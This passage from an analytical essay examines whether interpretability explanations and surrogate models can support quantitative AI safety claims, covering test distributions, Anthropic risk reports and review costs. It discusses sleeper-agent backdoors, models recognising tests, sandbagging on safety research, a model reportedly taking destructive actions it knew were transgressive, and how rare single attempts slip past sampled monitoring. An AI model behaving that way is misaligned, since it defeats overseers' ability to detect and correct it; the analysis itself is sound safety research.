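These bounds apply to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test. If no input is more than r times as common in use as in the test, each unsafe input contributes at most r times as much to the overall rate, so the developer has to multiply the bound by r. If r is 10, three million clean tests support a claim of only 10 in a million, and a claim of one in a million requires 30 million clean tests.

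Suppose one in 1,000 test requests is about drug doses, but the share rises to one in five when a hospital starts using the chatbot. Requests about doses are now 200 times as common. In the worst case, where every failure is about doses, a bound of one in a million becomes 200 in a million. If some kind of request appears in use but not in the test, r is infinite and the test gives no bound.

An average gives no protection when someone picks the inputs. If one request in a million produces a harmful answer, a person who finds that request can send it every time. Someone guessing at random, at one request per second, would find one in less than 12 days on average, and people who try to break safeguards search more deliberately than that.

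Training can also find and exploit rare cases without anyone deliberately searching for them, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out. Their example is a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. If researchers edit the reward model using a circuit that is slightly wrong, the model in training may drift toward inputs where the edit fails, because it scores highly there. They offer this as speculation, but the logic is the same as in any attack. In either case, the developer needs a limit on worst-case disagreement, such as a certified bound, or a way to block untested kinds of input.

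### Testing the network directly

A strong objection to using a surrogate to bound a rate is that the developer could get the same bound by running the same tests on the network alone. If the surrogate is never unsafe, the unsafe-side disagreements are the network's unsafe outputs, so the same three million tests bound the rate of both. To recognise an unsafe-side disagreement, someone still has to judge whether the network's output is harmful, which is all that direct testing requires.

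A surrogate that is sometimes unsafe makes the bound worse. The right-hand side of the inequality is the probability that at least one of the two models is unsafe, which can't be lower than the probability that the network is unsafe. In the table above, testing the network directly would find 11,000 unsafe outputs, while using the surrogate gives a bound of 16,000.

The objection is right when a safety claim states only how often the network behaves a certain way on inputs like those in the test. In that case, the developer should test the network and leave the explanation out of the argument. An explanation belongs there only if it provides evidence that the tests can't, or provides the same evidence with less effort.

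An explanation can help a developer choose where to test. Suppose it implies that harmful answers can arise only from one kind of request, which makes up 1% of traffic. Then 30,000 tests on that kind with no harmful answers limit its failure rate to one in 10,000, or at most one harmful answer per million requests overall. Getting the same bound by testing on all traffic would take a hundred times as many tests. But the smaller test supports the bound only if the explanation is right about the other 99% of traffic.

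Using an explanation to look for failures is much safer, because a harmful answer still counts as a failure even if the reasoning that led the tester to it was wrong. The names circuit is inaccurate but still useful for this, because its failures on kisses and necklaces give a tester a reason to vary the object.

An explanation can also shorten a proof, though so far only for small networks or single layers.

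Even without a proof, an explanation can give a reason to expect certain behaviour on untested inputs. For example, Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict failures on long nested lists, which no number of tests on short lists would have revealed. But such a prediction depends on the explanation's faithfulness as well as its fidelity.

Even careful explanations of a mechanism can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe one team's 2023 explanation of how small networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Such an explanation gives some reason to expect good behaviour on new inputs, but the strength of that reason is hard to quantify.

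Finally, a surrogate can save money when judging harm is expensive and checking agreement is cheap. Suppose a network recommends drug doses, and pharmacists have established that a short dosing rule never recommends a dangerous one. If judging a recommendation costs $5, judging three million would cost $15 million. But wherever the network and the rule recommend the same dose, the dose is safe, and a computer can check whether they agree for almost nothing. If the two disagree on 2% of recommendations, pharmacists would have to judge only 60,000, at a cost of $300,000.

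This is probably the best answer to the objection, since it gives the same bound with a fiftieth of the resources. It requires a surrogate that people can verify and outputs that a computer can compare. A computer can compare doses, but it usually can't compare chatbot replies, because two safe replies rarely match word for word and deciding whether they mean the same thing requires another judgement.

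### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Published cut-offs for explanations are far looser than one in a million. Hanna and colleagues ask a circuit to keep 85% of the network's performance, as does Elimadi. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, takes the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80%. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) also uses 80%, for models given speech and text that contradict each other. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic, is much stricter. Its search adds 20 edges at a time until the circuit's score is between 99% and 101% of the network's. Huang and colleagues used common sense to choose a 90% match for their programs.

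None of these studies derives its cut-off from a safety claim. The researchers wanted something small enough to study and used the cut-off to end the search, which is reasonable for finding a hypothesis to test. Barez and colleagues propose a shared framework for evaluating explanations, but concede that its thresholds "may lack theoretical grounding" and will need calibration.

Most of these cut-offs can't be converted into a rate of disagreement. A circuit that keeps 80% of the network's preference for the right answer on every sentence always chooses the same answer as the network. Another circuit might keep all of the preference on four sentences in five and lean very slightly towards the wrong answer on the rest. It also scores about 80%, but it disagrees with the network on 20% of sentences.

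The 99–101% window has the same weakness. *The Validation Gap* averages the percentages over all inputs, so scores that are too high can cancel ones that are too low. A high score also doesn't identify a circuit as the mechanism for a particular task. In *GKnow*, a circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher on predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit found for the pronoun task.

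Huang and colleagues' 90% match can be converted into a limit on the rate of unsafe outputs, but the limit is high. If a program never gave an unsafe output and matched its network on 90% of inputs, the network could still give up to 100,000 unsafe outputs per million. A developer making a safety claim has to start with the number of harmful outputs the claim permits and work out how much disagreement is acceptable.

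### Interpretability in safety cases and system cards

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers write safety cases for cars, health care and high-rise buildings, and some researchers want them for the most advanced AI systems.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that a safety argument has to use models and abstractions because the system is too complicated to argue about directly. On this view, an explanation may simplify as long as the safety case lists the simplification among its assumptions. But the paper also warns that aviation-level reliability takes far more rigour and evidence than everyday reliability. For catastrophic risks, it predicts that developers will need both a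 design that makes failure unlikely and strong, independent defences in case it fails anyway.

In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks investigating the model. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that they would have found misaligned goals if those goals were active in a broad variety of contexts. It didn't think they would have found misalignment that appears only in contexts they hadn't studied. Looking inside the network doesn't remove the problem of the evaluation distribution, because the researchers still have to choose which inputs to run.

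Anthropic also tests its audits on models it has deliberately misaligned. In one exercise, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but three is a very small sample. An audit that caught only 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The three models also hadn't been trained to conceal their sabotage.

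By April, Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the model's overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating combines the chance that the model would attempt something harmful with the chance that it would succeed. The evidence includes audits, monitoring of training data, experience with earlier models and internal use. Anthropic says that a "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models gives it further reassurance. Because this work supplements the other evidence, the rating doesn't appear to depend on any particular explanation of the model being accurate.

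Some of that work examines whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. This matters for every bound that rests on tests, and ordinary tests can't easily show it. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition in the model's activations, even when its written reasoning didn't mention a test. The researchers then suppressed those representations to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

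Anthropic had already relied on this kind of evidence for Opus 4.6. According to Upstox, it cited interpretability tools and behaviour in pilot use as reasons to think that the model's ability to recognise tests wasn't hiding important problems. This seems a good use of an imperfect explanation, because the intervention doesn't require a description of the whole network. If the intervention makes behaviour worse, the developer learns that the test results were too optimistic. If behaviour doesn't change, the evidence is weaker, because the researchers may have suppressed the wrong thing.

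Other interpretability work helps explain behaviour that researchers have already seen. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, lists features that researchers found in one of the model's layers, including "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware while taking them that they were "transgressive". That finding can help developers choose a remedy, since teaching the model which actions are off limits would do little good if it already knows. But the finding doesn't put an upper bound on how often the model takes such actions.

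In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. An Anthropic system card from September also refers to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating changed because of the models' behavior, and no explanation of their internals had been strong enough to prevent the change.

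According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the August risk report makes its argument in eight claims. The central claim is that models are unlikely to be able to reason, plan or act harmfully without leaving evidence that Anthropic would notice. If that is true, the lack of such evidence counts in a model's favour. The report breaks the total risk into parts and writes each as a product of probabilities. But it rates these probabilities in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", so nobody can multiply them or compare the result with a limit such as one in a million.

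Part of the argument is that a model trying to cause harm would probably try many times, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. If monitoring covers a random tenth of attempts and detects every harmful one it covers, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts, but only a 10% chance of catching a model that tries only once. The argument is therefore weakest for rare misbehaviour in unusual contexts, which is also what Anthropic's interpretability researchers thought they would miss.

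### Could interpretability carry the main claim?

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should ever be the main support for a safety claim. Barez and colleagues describe an "ambitious" approach, whose goal is a complete account of how a network works, with verified guarantees. They also describe a "pragmatic" approach, whose followers look for tools that help with particular safety problems without waiting for full understanding.

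The best argument for the ambitious approach is that behavioural tests can miss a fault that a developer can find inside the network. Barez and colleagues cite "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. Standard behavioural tests didn't reveal the problem, but other researchers could detect it from the models' activations. If faults like this arise by themselves in more capable models, a safety claim based only on behaviour could be badly wrong.

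The pragmatic side can reply that current tools rarely offer this advantage. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, AI agents that investigate other models showed no clear gain from using interpretability tools. Explaining a large model also takes a lot of resources, which may leave fewer for other safeguards. Barez and colleagues themselves conclude that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence.

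For now, the pragmatic side has the better case. A single account of a large network can't support a bound of one in a million when most of the network remains unexplained. The sleeper-agent result justifies looking inside, because a detector can find one kind of fault without a full explanation of the network. But finding nothing is weak evidence that no fault exists, particularly if the detector examines a surrogate instead of the network. Barez and colleagues note that a network can contain a mechanism its surrogate lacks, even when both give the same outputs.

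### When the explanation falls short

A developer whose explanation disagrees with the network too often can make a narrower claim. Barez and colleagues suggest writing that "no deception circuit was found" among the top-scoring tenth of components, rather than that no such circuit exists. A developer can also restrict a claim to the kinds of input where surrogate and network agree, such as short requests in English. The claim then doesn't cover any other inputs, so the deployed system must be able to recognise them and block them or send them elsewhere.

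Another option is to enlarge the explanation, but it can quickly become too large to be useful, as when one of Elimadi's circuits grew to about half the network. It's better to find the inputs where the explanation disagrees with the network and add the parts missing for those inputs, as Zhang and colleagues did when they restored heads to the names circuit. Even then, the total disagreement may stay far above what the claim allows.

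The developer can instead run the surrogate in place of the network, as Bastani and colleagues did with their Pong tree. Disagreement between the two then no longer threatens the safety claim. This isn't an option for a chatbot, but it could suit a lender, since many different models often predict about equally well, as Vidal and Ferry point out, and one of them may be readable.

The last option is to run both the network and the surrogate, and have a person review disagreements before a decision takes effect. With a 2% disagreement rate, a lender that handles a million applications a year would have to review 20,000 of them. At five minutes each, that takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time employee, and costs about $67,000 at $40 an hour. If the lender only wants to prevent bad loans, it can skip the cases where the network declines and the surrogate approves, which would halve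 the cost if they make up half the disagreements.

A review also improves the original bound. If reviewers miss a share m of the unsafe outputs they see, then

P(unsafe output gets through) ≤ P(g unsafe) + m × P(unsafe-side disagreement).

Suppose the surrogate is never unsafe, unsafe-side disagreement is 1%, and reviewers miss one case in 20. Then at most 500 unsafe outputs per million get through, compared with 10,000 without review. Reaching one in a million would require reviewers who miss only one case in 10,000, which is unrealistic for people reading thousands of similar cases. Someone who chooses the inputs can also flood the reviewers with disagreements until the reviewers start to rush.

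Comparing outputs can't catch a failure that the surrogate shares. If both models approve the same bad loan, nobody reviews it. The comparison also misses harm that no single output reveals. One risk Anthropic considers is that a model quietly does less than its best on safety research. A surrogate trained to imitate that model would learn to do the same mediocre work, so the two would agree.

As an explanation gets better, it shares more of the network's failures, so comparing the two catches fewer of them. When Zhang and colleagues tested the restored heads, GPT-2 chose the wrong name 225 times. Comparing GPT-2 with the original names circuit would have flagged 193 of those mistakes, while comparing it with the larger circuit, which explains the mistakes much better, would have flagged only 56. A developer who wants to understand a network's failures and also catch them in use may therefore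 need two surrogates, one that reproduces the network's mistakes and one that doesn't.
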